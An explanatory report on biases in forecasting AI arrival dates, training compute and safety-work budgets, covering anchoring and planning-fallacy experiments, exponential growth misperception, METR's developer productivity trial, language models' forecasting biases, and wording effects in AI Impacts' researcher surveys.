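# Biases in forecasting AI timelines, training compute and safety-work budgets

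## What is forecast, and what counts as a bias

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach given abilities, how much computation developers will use to train them, and how much work it will take to make them safe. Governments, companies and research funders plan around these estimates. Errors partly cancel out over many forecasts unless they lean in one direction, and the evidence conflicts on which direction they lean. Research on completed projects finds that people underestimate the time and cost of their work, but most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored in recent years underestimated the speed of progress.

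### The three quantities and who uses them

A date forecast names the year in which AI will pass some milestone, or gives a probability that it will do so by a certain year. The milestone may be as narrow as a test score or as broad as those in surveys of researchers, which ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is the point at which machines could take over every occupation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that officials need such dates to set national policy, investors to allocate capital and laboratory leaders to plan research. They also point out that a researcher who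 predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is dating the first system with the ability and the economist is dating its effect on the economy.

Some milestones are points on a measurable scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a human professional an hour. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. A forecaster can predict when the horizon will reach a working week, and others can later check the prediction.

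Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate training compute. If the model's design is public, one can multiply the number of operations in a forward pass (one run from input to output) by three, then by the amount of data processed. The factor of three accounts for the backward pass, which computes the corrections and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The paper's example is a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained for 300,000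 steps on 25,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Its forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token, so the training compute is roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

If a model's design is secret, analysts can estimate its training compute by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved. That share ranged from about 25% to about 60% in the large training runs that Epoch AI lists, so a wrong guess can throw off the estimate by a factor of two. People therefore often score compute forecasts against an "actual" figure that is also an estimate.

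A compute requirement is the training compute a forecaster thinks is needed to reach a stated ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 10²⁶ FLOP. Modellers use both to turn trends in computing into forecast dates. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set thresholds in training FLOP, as the forum post *FLOP Around and Find Out* notes, so the number of models they cover in five years will depend on how training compute grows.

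A safety-work budget is the staff, money, compute and calendar time that an organisation sets aside for making AI systems safe. Laboratories and grant-makers who draw one up rely, openly or not, on a forecast of how much work is needed. They also rely on a date forecast to work out how much time is left. If the forecast date is too late and the estimate of the work is too small, they will assign too few people and start them too late.

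### Forecasts, targets, promises and budgets

A forecast is a belief about what will happen. A target is a result that somebody wants, a commitment is a promise to deliver a result, and a budget allocates resources. People often confuse these. McConnell writes in *Software Estimation: Demystifying the Black Art* (2006) that executives who ask for an estimate are often asking for a commitment or for a plan to meet a target.

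Mixing up different kinds of estimate can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold logged 32 projects at a Norwegian software company over two years and asked for the most likely effort on each. Most of the answers were a different kind of figure, usually the most likely effort plus a buffer for risk, or a number derived from the price agreed with the customer. The six estimates of most likely effort were too low, with an average overrun of 11%. The 17 that typically contained a buffer were 8% too high. Without the stated buffers, those 17 would also have been too low, with overruns of about 10%. Six projects at one firm are too few to establish how large overruns usually are, but they show that a record of estimates means little unless one knows what kind of number people wrote down.

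Checking an estimate's accuracy also requires that the work delivered match the work estimated. Grimstad and colleagues describe a project in which one set of changes ran two weeks late, yet the team met its fixed deadline, on budget, by cutting testing. An outside survey would have recorded an almost perfect estimate. AI developers could likewise cut safety testing to release on the promised day, which would hide that they had underestimated the work.

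A correct forecast of the "most likely" duration can still be too short more often than not. Suppose a task has a 40% chance of taking 10 months, a 35% chance of taking 14 and a 25% chance of taking 24. The most likely duration is 10 months, the median is 14 and the average is 14.9. A team that correctly gives 10 months as the most likely duration will overrun 60% of the time. Surveys of AI timelines usually report medians, and a fair test of a median is whether about half of the outcomes fall on each side.

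A forecast can also become a target. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, began as an observation. Sarma and colleagues write that chip makers then planned around it and worked to keep up with it. They expect something similar with AI, where forecasts of early dates attract money and talent that may bring the milestone forward. When a forecast may have helped cause the outcome, its accuracy is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

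### Bias, noise and overconfidence

Bias is error that leans in one direction on average over many forecasts, while noise is scatter with no consistent direction. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain the difference with two tosses of a fair coin, where the forecaster has to give the probability of two heads. Without other information, the right answer is 25%. A biased forecaster, who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, answers 36% and is too high in every round. A noisy forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and answers 50% if it was heads or 0% if it was tails. These answers average the correct 25%, but they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

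A forecaster who really has seen the first toss also answers 0% or 50%, but these answers vary with the outcome because the forecaster has information about it. So a wide spread of forecast dates for AI is not by itself evidence of noise, since some of the forecasters may know more than others.

Satopää and colleagues then separated the components in data from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, and this was true even of the training meant to remove biases. If AI forecasting is similar, bias may be the smaller part of the total error, though it is the part a planner can correct for in advance.

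Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100%. For example, someone whose 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time is overconfident, whether or not the misses fall on the same side. Overconfidence does not by itself make forecast dates too early or too late, or compute forecasts too high or too low, but it tends to leave budgets with too little in reserve.

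To detect a lean one needs a measure that keeps the sign of each error. For dates the usual choice is the mean signed error,

mean signed error = (1/n) × Σ (forecast year − actual year),

where n is the number of forecasts. A positive value means that the forecasts were too late on average, a negative one that they were too early. The invented record below has two forecasters and four milestones.

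| Milestone | Actual year | Forecaster A | Error of A | Forecaster B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2018 | 2020 | +2 | 2022 | +4 |
| 2 | 2020 | 2024 | +4 | 2017 | −3 |
| 3 | 2021 | 2024 | +3 | 2023 | +2 |
| 4 | 2024 | 2027 | +3 | 2021 | −3 |
| Mean error, ignoring signs | | | 3 | | 3 |
| Mean signed error | | | +3 | | 0 |

Forecasters A and B both miss by three years on average, but only A's errors are mostly in one direction, too late. Moving all of A's forecasts three years earlier would cut the average miss to half a year. B's forecasts are too early about as often as too late, so moving them all by the same amount would not reduce the average miss.

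The exact error in a forecast date is unknown until the milestone is reached. If someone forecast an event for 2022 and it has not happened by 2026, the forecast is at least four years too early, but an average over milestones that AI has reached excludes it. Leaving these cases out makes a set of forecasts look later than it was.

Amounts such as training compute range over many powers of ten, and for them a ratio works better than a difference. The signed log error is

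signed log error = log₁₀(forecast / outcome).

A value of −1 means that the forecast was ten times, or one order of magnitude, too low. Percentages would be misleading because a forecast ten times too high is 900% over, while one ten times too low is only 90% under. A person who made one of each would seem to be 405% too high on average, although the log errors, +1 and −1, cancel. In *Measures of model performance based on the log accuracy ratio*, Morley, Brito and Welling (2018) used the same ratio to measure bias in space-weather models because they wanted results that did not depend on the scale of the data. Sign conventions differ, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) puts the outcome in the numerator, so a positive value there means that the forecast was too low.

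### Where each bias would push

Psychologists and survey researchers have named several specific distortions. The table shows the direction in which each would shift forecasts of the three quantities if it affected them. Evidence is needed to establish whether each one does, and how strongly.

| Distortion | Meaning | Dates | Training compute | Safety-work budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | Underestimating the time, cost or trouble of a piece of work | Too early, if the forecaster treats the milestone as work to finish | Too low, for a planned training run | Too small |
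| Planning fallacy | Predicting that one's own task will finish sooner than similar past tasks did, while knowing that they ran late | Too early, for one's own project | Too low, for one's own training run | Too small |
| Anchoring | A number considered beforehand, relevant or not, pulls the estimate towards it | Towards the anchor | Too low, if the anchor is today's largest run and runs are growing | Too small, if the anchor is last year's budget and the need has grown |
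| Exponential growth bias | Underestimating a quantity that multiplies by a constant factor each period | Too late | Too low | Too small or too late, if the plan relies on the late date |
| Framing effect | A change of wording that should not matter changes the answer | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Selection effect | Who forecasts, who answers or which forecasts people record distorts the result | Too early, if enthusiasts answer more often | Depends on who forecasts | Depends on who forecasts |

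Exponential growth bias makes forecasts of amounts too low and forecasts of dates too late. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 35-fold in three. Someone who extends the first year's gain as a straight line expects a rise of just under 8-fold after three years, a signed log error of about −0.65. The same person would expect the 35-fold rise after fifteen years, twelve years too late. Few people are likely to reason this linearly, and laboratory experiments can measure how far they do.

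The planning fallacy, by contrast, concerns predictions about one's own task. A laboratory head who predicts when the laboratory will finish its next system can commit it. An academic who answers a survey about HLMI is mostly judging other people's work, so the planning fallacy in its strict sense does not apply to that judgement. A selection effect can skew the published record through whose forecasts are included, even if every forecaster reasons well from what they know.

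"Optimistic" is ambiguous when it describes a date forecast. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) called predictions of human-level AI "likely to be biased toward optimism by roughly decades", meaning that they were too early. Sarma and colleagues also use the word for early dates. But someone who fears that AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it would call a late date optimistic. The same person might also expect safety work to go quickly, which is optimism in the ordinary sense but is unrelated to the arrival date. In the rest of this report, date forecasts are described as "too early" or "too late", and "optimism bias" refers only to underestimating a piece of work.

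### Why one miss does not prove a bias

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sound, because events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen one time in ten. Among ten unrelated events with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%. Satopää and colleagues consider it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from noise in probability forecasts of a single event; one needs forecasts of many events. Even four errors in a row in the same direction, like forecaster A's, would occur in one record in eight if each error were equally likely to go either way.

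Counting forecasts is not enough, though, because forecasts of related milestones tend to be wrong together. If ten AI milestones each had a sound forecast of 10% and were independent, all ten would come true only once in ten billion times, so seeing this happen would discredit the forecaster. But if all ten depended on one development, such as a training method working far better than expected, they would all come true one time in ten, and the record would contain a single surprise counted ten times. Real milestones lie somewhere between full independence and full dependence.

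Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. Agreement among a hundred such forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent ones. Similarly, fifty questions about language models, all resolved in the same year by people who read the same papers, may provide only a handful of independent tests.

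## Laboratory experiments on anchoring, planning and growth

Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing, such as a number mentioned in a question, and randomly assigning people to one of the two versions. Any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce then comes from the change. Records of real forecasts rarely allow this, because people who saw an early date usually differ in other ways from people who saw a late one. But most of these experiments took minutes, and none of those below asked anyone to predict when a technology a decade away would arrive.

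### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this anchoring effect.

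The anchoring index expresses the pull as a share of the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (mean estimate with high anchor − mean estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Using medians instead of means, the index for the wheel-of-fortune experiment is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. Moving the anchors to absurd extremes enlarges the denominator and can make a strong effect look small. To avoid this, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates.

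*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with 36 separate samples, 6,344 people in all, and found a significant anchoring effect for every question in every sample. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.93 in the original study. The anchors were true but uninformative bounds. People who learned that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, and people who learned that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. The gap between these guesses was 0.52 times the gap between the anchors, a ratio called the anchoring index.

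Anchors that seem informative about the answer may work differently from random ones, such as a number from a spun wheel. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect (0.825 standard deviations) that stayed large after a correction for unpublished null results. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, and smaller when participants had an incentive to be accurate. The famous wheel experiment may therefore show one of the weaker forms of anchoring. AI forecasters mostly encounter anchors that seem informative, such as a colleague's published date, the size of last year's largest training run or a year named in a survey question.

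### Anchors in professional estimates

Software developers estimate their own work for a living, which makes them a better comparison for AI forecasters than students guessing the height of a mountain. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, asked 410 of them, from 15 companies in seven countries, how many lines of code an hour they had written on their last project. Beforehand, a random half answered whether it was more than 1 line, and the rest whether it was less than 200. Among developers without prior training in biases, the mean estimate was 92.85 lines after the high anchor and 19.17 after the low one:

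anchoring index = (92.85 − 19.17) / (200 − 1) = 0.37.

This is almost the same as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, although the developers were judging their own finished work. Nobody knew their true productivity, so the experiment shows how far the anchors moved the answers but not which group was more accurate.

Most of these data came from an earlier experiment by Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad. According to a 2012 review of that experiment on It Will Never Work in Theory, a site that summarises software research, the bias was present in every country studied, with no strong or systematic differences between them. This is evidence against anchoring being specific to one working culture, but the two papers are not independent confirmations because their participants overlap.

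Anchors also affect estimates of future work. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes doctoral experiments by the psychologist Erik Løhre with 381 professional developers. One group considered whether a library system would take less than 10 hours to build and then estimated 30 hours, while a control group without an anchor estimated about 60. For a different program, developers who first considered whether it would take less than 1,000 hours estimated 160 hours on average, compared with 40 in the control group.

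The two anchors had similar effects in proportion to their distance from the control estimates. The 10-hour anchor was a sixth of the control estimate and halved the answers, while the 1,000-hour anchor was 25 times the control estimate and quadrupled them. On a logarithmic scale, both groups moved about 40% of the way to the anchor (log 2 / log 6 = 0.39 and log 4 / log 25 = 0.43). Two tasks are far too few to establish a constant, and nobody has measured whether compute forecasters behave like this, but a similar shift could produce a large error in a compute forecast. Suppose a forecaster's unprompted estimate for some future training run is 100 times today's largest run. If considering today's run first pulled the estimate 40% of the way towards it on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster would say about 16 times. If the unprompted estimate was right, the signed log error would be −0.8.

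People also seem bad at noticing how anchors affect their estimates. Shepperd and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers heard how long a customer expected a job to take, with a warning that the customer was not competent to judge. The expectation strongly affected their estimates, but they said it had affected them only a little or not at all.

### Why anchors work, and what that means for experts

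Psychologists disagree about the cause. Shepperd and colleagues describe three partly overlapping explanations, each with some evidence. These explanations have different implications for people who know a subject well.

If anchoring is caused by insufficient adjustment, people start at the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. Expertise helps to the extent that it narrows the range of plausible values. Someone who knows that a task takes between 50 and 70 hours cannot stop at 30, but someone who thinks an AI milestone could plausibly arrive at any time between 2030 and 2070 is much less protected from the anchor. Under this explanation, forecasters can also anchor without being prompted, for example by starting from last year's figure.

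According to the selective-recall explanation, the bias starts earlier, when a person first considers the anchor. Considering whether a milestone will arrive by 2030 brings to mind reasons why it might, and these reasons are still easy to recall when the person chooses a date. Experts know more facts in favour of both early and late dates, so expertise might not help much. Deliberately searching for reasons why the anchor is wrong should help.

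People may also treat the number as a hint from someone who may know something. This fits the weaker effects of random numbers in the meta-analysis, though it cannot easily explain the original wheel experiment. If this is the main cause of anchoring, some anchoring is reasonable. An AI researcher who moves a forecast towards a respected colleague's date may be learning from it, so a cluster of forecasts around one well-known date would not by itself prove bias.

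### Predicted and actual completion times

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why plans run late. In an experiment they cited, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles than on drawing one once from a bag with 50%. The chance of seven reds in a row is only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%, but people seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little. A project with seven independent steps, each 90% likely to finish on time, has the same 48% chance that no step is late. A safety plan can also suffer from the reverse error when any one failure is enough to cause trouble, because people start from the small chance that a given part fails and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

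Buehler, Griffin and Ross ran the best-known direct test of the planning fallacy, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Their predictions for the case in which everything went as poorly as it possibly could averaged 48.6 days, which was still about a week less than the actual average.

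Other experiments in the same paper examined why. Participants who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the work would go and said little about how earlier work had gone. They attributed past delays to one-off outside causes, which made those delays seem irrelevant to the next task. Observers, who predicted somebody else's completion time, made more use of that person's record and tended to predict too long a time. A researcher who predicts the date of an AI milestone is usually closer to the observers' position than to the students'.

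A student can estimate the hours of work on a thesis correctly and still finish late, because other courses and delays get in the way. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed research on estimates of working time alone in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012) and found that people often underestimate long tasks but tend to overestimate short ones. Part of this pattern could arise without wishful thinking. If people are unsure how long a task will take and lean towards a typical duration, they will guess too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

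Applying an overrun measured on one size of task to another would therefore be a mistake. An engineer who overestimates the time needed for a ten-minute fix may still underestimate a two-year research programme, and safety work consists largely of such long programmes.

### Exponential growth

People underestimate products even when they can see all the factors. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high-school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and gave another group the same product in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so the signed log errors were −1.9 and −1.3. The students who saw the small numbers first underestimated more, as expected if they multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

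In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants series such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for an intuitive estimate of the value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to answer with less than a tenth of the correct value, which is a signed log error below −1. The underestimation got worse as the growth rate rose, and presenting the series as a graph did not prevent it.

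Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment tested unaided intuition about a series that grows at a constant rate. A compute analyst can avoid the arithmetic error by plotting the data on a logarithmic scale and extending the straight line. The analyst still has to judge whether the growth rate will hold, which the experiment did not test. The result applies more to people who form an impression of AI progress without doing the calculation, and these may include experts when a survey gives them a minute per question.

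### Which remedies worked

Telling people to ignore an anchor does little to reduce its effect. Shepperd and colleagues cite a study in which developers were given a client's guess before making their own estimates. In the instructions, the client admitted to having no experience with software, guessed two months and invited a better estimate. The developers' estimates still moved strongly towards two months.

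The researchers' own remedy was a two-to-three-hour workshop on cognitive biases, held immediately before the estimation task. Developers who attended gave mean estimates of 37.73 lines an hour after the high anchor and 13.20 after the low one. The anchoring index fell to (37.73 − 13.20) / 199 = 0.12, a third of its value without the workshop. The spread of estimates also fell by about two-thirds.

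There are reasons to doubt this apparently large success. Shepperd and colleagues did not assign developers to the workshop at random; they compared attendees with other developers, many from different companies and countries. They left out three countries with unusually high or low estimates, which made the groups more comparable but not equivalent. If the workshop had weakened both anchors, it should have lowered the high-anchor estimates and raised the low-anchor ones, but the median fell from 100 to 30 after the high anchor and stayed at 10 after the low one. The workshop also covered over-optimism, so it may simply have made developers more modest about their productivity. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the day.

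Bias training has had mixed results. Shepperd and colleagues cite one programme with a positive but not very large effect, and another, in the oil and gas industry, that reduced overconfidence but not anchoring. Asking people to consider why the anchor might be wrong has reduced anchoring somewhat, as has giving them a more relevant number to start from, but neither came close to eliminating it.

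Buehler, Griffin and Ross had more success with the planning fallacy. The optimism bias disappeared when participants not only recalled past tasks but also had to connect them to the prediction at hand, for example by describing how the new task could take as long as earlier ones had. Organisations can similarly adjust a plan for the overruns of comparable projects. By contrast, Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved estimates of growth.

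### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Some timeline models assume that AI tools speed up AI research and that the faster research produces better tools. The forecast date then depends strongly on the assumed speed-up, which forecasters can estimate by asking people who use the tools. METR tested how reliable those people's answers are in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

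Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR consulted had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

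The developers' mistake persisted after they had finished the work, so it was not the planning fallacy. They knew roughly how long a task had taken with AI, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. Anyone who estimates a speed-up from experience has this problem. A timeline model based on the developers' uncorrected impressions would have had the sign of the effect wrong and, other things being equal, produced a date that was too early.

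METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which changed who took part, and some withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. AI probably saved a lot of time on those tasks, so the measured savings were likely too small. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data too weak for a reliable estimate.

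The 19% slowdown should not be used to model current tools. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to distrust self-reported speed-ups, but it comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and the selection effect kept the follow-up from being a clean replication. Subtracting 39 percentage points from every developer's estimate would be rash.

### Language models as forecasters

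People now use language models to make forecasts and write about them, so it matters that the models can share human biases. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models, all now old, for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. In their anchoring test, a model chose what percentage of a budget to allocate, either straight away or after a question such as whether it intended to allocate more than 87%.

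In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about scientific advances published after the models' training data ended. The full set covers 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026. Each model's predicted dates were too late on average, by 4.9 months (LLaMA 3.3) to 35.9 months (GPT-4o). For example, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a pharmacological result that came out in December 2025. On yes/no questions about whether an advance would happen, the models scored close to 50%, and one could have scored 57% by always answering no.

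The forecasts look late partly because every date question concerns an advance that had appeared by March 2026, which leaves out slower ones. This selection cannot explain all of the error, because the average errors of LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o differ by 31 months even though their training data end within two months of each other. Access to more information from before the cut-off improved the forecasts but did not eliminate the errors.

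Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a lean that needs no known outcome. They asked 16 models for the probability that something succeeds and, separately, for the probability that it fails, and computed

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Consistent answers add up to 100 and give a skew of zero. Fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a negative skew. The skew vanished when the question stated the true rate. A warning about optimism bias removed only about a third of GPT-5.4's skew.

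The tendencies are consistent, but "optimism" may be the wrong name for them. A model that gives success 60% and failure 50% has a skew of +10, yet it may be overestimating both outcomes equally. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20% when the true chance is even is too optimistic, but has a skew of zero. A positive skew is better evidence that a model overestimates whichever outcome the question names. For AI timelines, this suggests asking a model both whether a milestone will arrive by 2030 and whether it will not, and distrusting either answer alone if the two probabilities do not add up to 100%.

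### From the laboratory to AI forecasts

Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, describes a field experiment on anchoring by Jørgensen and Grimstad, who paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five software projects. Some companies received specifications with misleading additions, such as a client's unrealistically low expectation of the cost. These additions affected the estimates much less than similar manipulations had in laboratories. The companies had more time and more relevant information than a participant answering a questionnaire, and so do most people who publish AI forecasts.

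This makes it unsafe to apply an index of 0.37 to forecasts of AI dates. The mechanisms are well established, but it is unknown how much each contributes to an expert's forecast ten or twenty years ahead.

The planning results apply most directly, because a team estimating its own safety research faces the same kind of task as Buehler's students, but a longer one. For AI dates, the closest equivalent to a laboratory test is a survey that randomly assigns AI researchers differently worded versions of the same question.

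## Surveys of AI researchers: question wording and who answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a survey with randomly assigned wordings four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The organisers wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, using two venues for the first two surveys and six for the last two. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they reused almost all of the earlier questions, which lets them compare answers across years. AI Impacts published the results of the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

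*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. A random half answered every date question in a "fixed-probabilities" version, estimating how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half answered a "fixed-years" version, estimating how likely the milestone was within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents were also randomly assigned a question about either HLMI or FAOL.

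With random groups, a large gap between the answers must come from the questions. Nobody has to wait for the outcome to measure that gap, because the actual year drops out when one signed error is subtracted from the other:

(forecast A − actual year) − (forecast B − actual year) = forecast A − forecast B.

If both versions refer to the same event, at least one of the forecast dates must be wrong by at least half the gap between them. For example, if the dates are 20 years apart, at least one is off by ten years or more. The gap does not show which date is closer, and both could be too early or both too late.

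### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues had also found later dates from the fixed-years group in 2016 and 2022. They do not know which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally in their published dates.

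The effect is already there in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median response to each question in the 2023 edition:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20, 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
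| FAOL | 40, 70, 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years gave a median of 30%. The question's wording also affected answers about narrower milestones. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could take over the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, but when the other group was asked when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

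One possible cause is that respondents anchor on the named periods. Someone who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take the list as a hint about the plausible range and spread the probability across it. Alternatively, respondents may be reluctant to type high percentages for events they have never seen. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by randomly giving one group periods of 5, 10 and 20 years and another group 20, 40 and 80. If respondents anchor on the list, the second group's implied dates should be later.

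### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%. Those for the first three editions come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last come from Portfolio. The final column divides the number of years from the survey to FAOL by the number of years from the survey to HLMI.

| Edition | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Ratio of waits |
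|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the two answers was more than 60 years in the first three editions and 56 years in the fourth. Both dates have moved closer to the present, and the gap is now larger in proportion to the time remaining than it was in 2016, so the smaller number of years does not mean that respondents have become more consistent.

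The definitions make it hard to justify the different dates by saying that the two questions describe different events. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A consistent respondent should therefore put FAOL no later than HLMI, but the surveys find the reverse. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap but describe HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A later date for FAOL would make sense under that description, but it is a much weaker condition than the one respondents saw.

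The questions also differ in other ways, as Grace and colleagues point out. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents who expect a war or a collapse could consistently give FAOL a later date. In the raw medians, the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, assuming no disruption, and FAOL a 10% chance within 50. If disruption accounted for the whole difference, the chance of avoiding it could be at most 10% / 50% = 20%. This estimate is rough because medians from different people do not multiply exactly, but respondents would have to think a major disruption of science about 80% likely within 50 years. That seems far too high to be what most of them had in mind.

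Some respondents may have misread the FAOL question. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that they expected people to bar AI from at least one job, or expected some humans to go on working. Either expectation could produce a very late date, even though respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues also wonder whether "occupation" brings physical work to mind more than "task" does. The respondents' examples give this little support. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77).

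Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would take longest to automate. Respondents who gave a date for HLMI did none of this. Thinking about the hardest case may well have made FAOL seem further off, much as people predict their own work will take longer after recalling obstacles. If so, the later date could be the more considered one, or the exercise could have made the obstacles too vivid. Asking a random group about FAOL without the preceding occupations would show how much those questions affect the date, but not which date is better.

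So a real difference in what the two questions ask explains at most part of the gap. If they do describe the same event, at least one of the 2024 dates is off by at least 28 years.

### From answers to a headline date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date from the survey responses; no respondent gave it as an answer. They fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every year, then averaged the probabilities across respondents and took the year when the average reached 50%.

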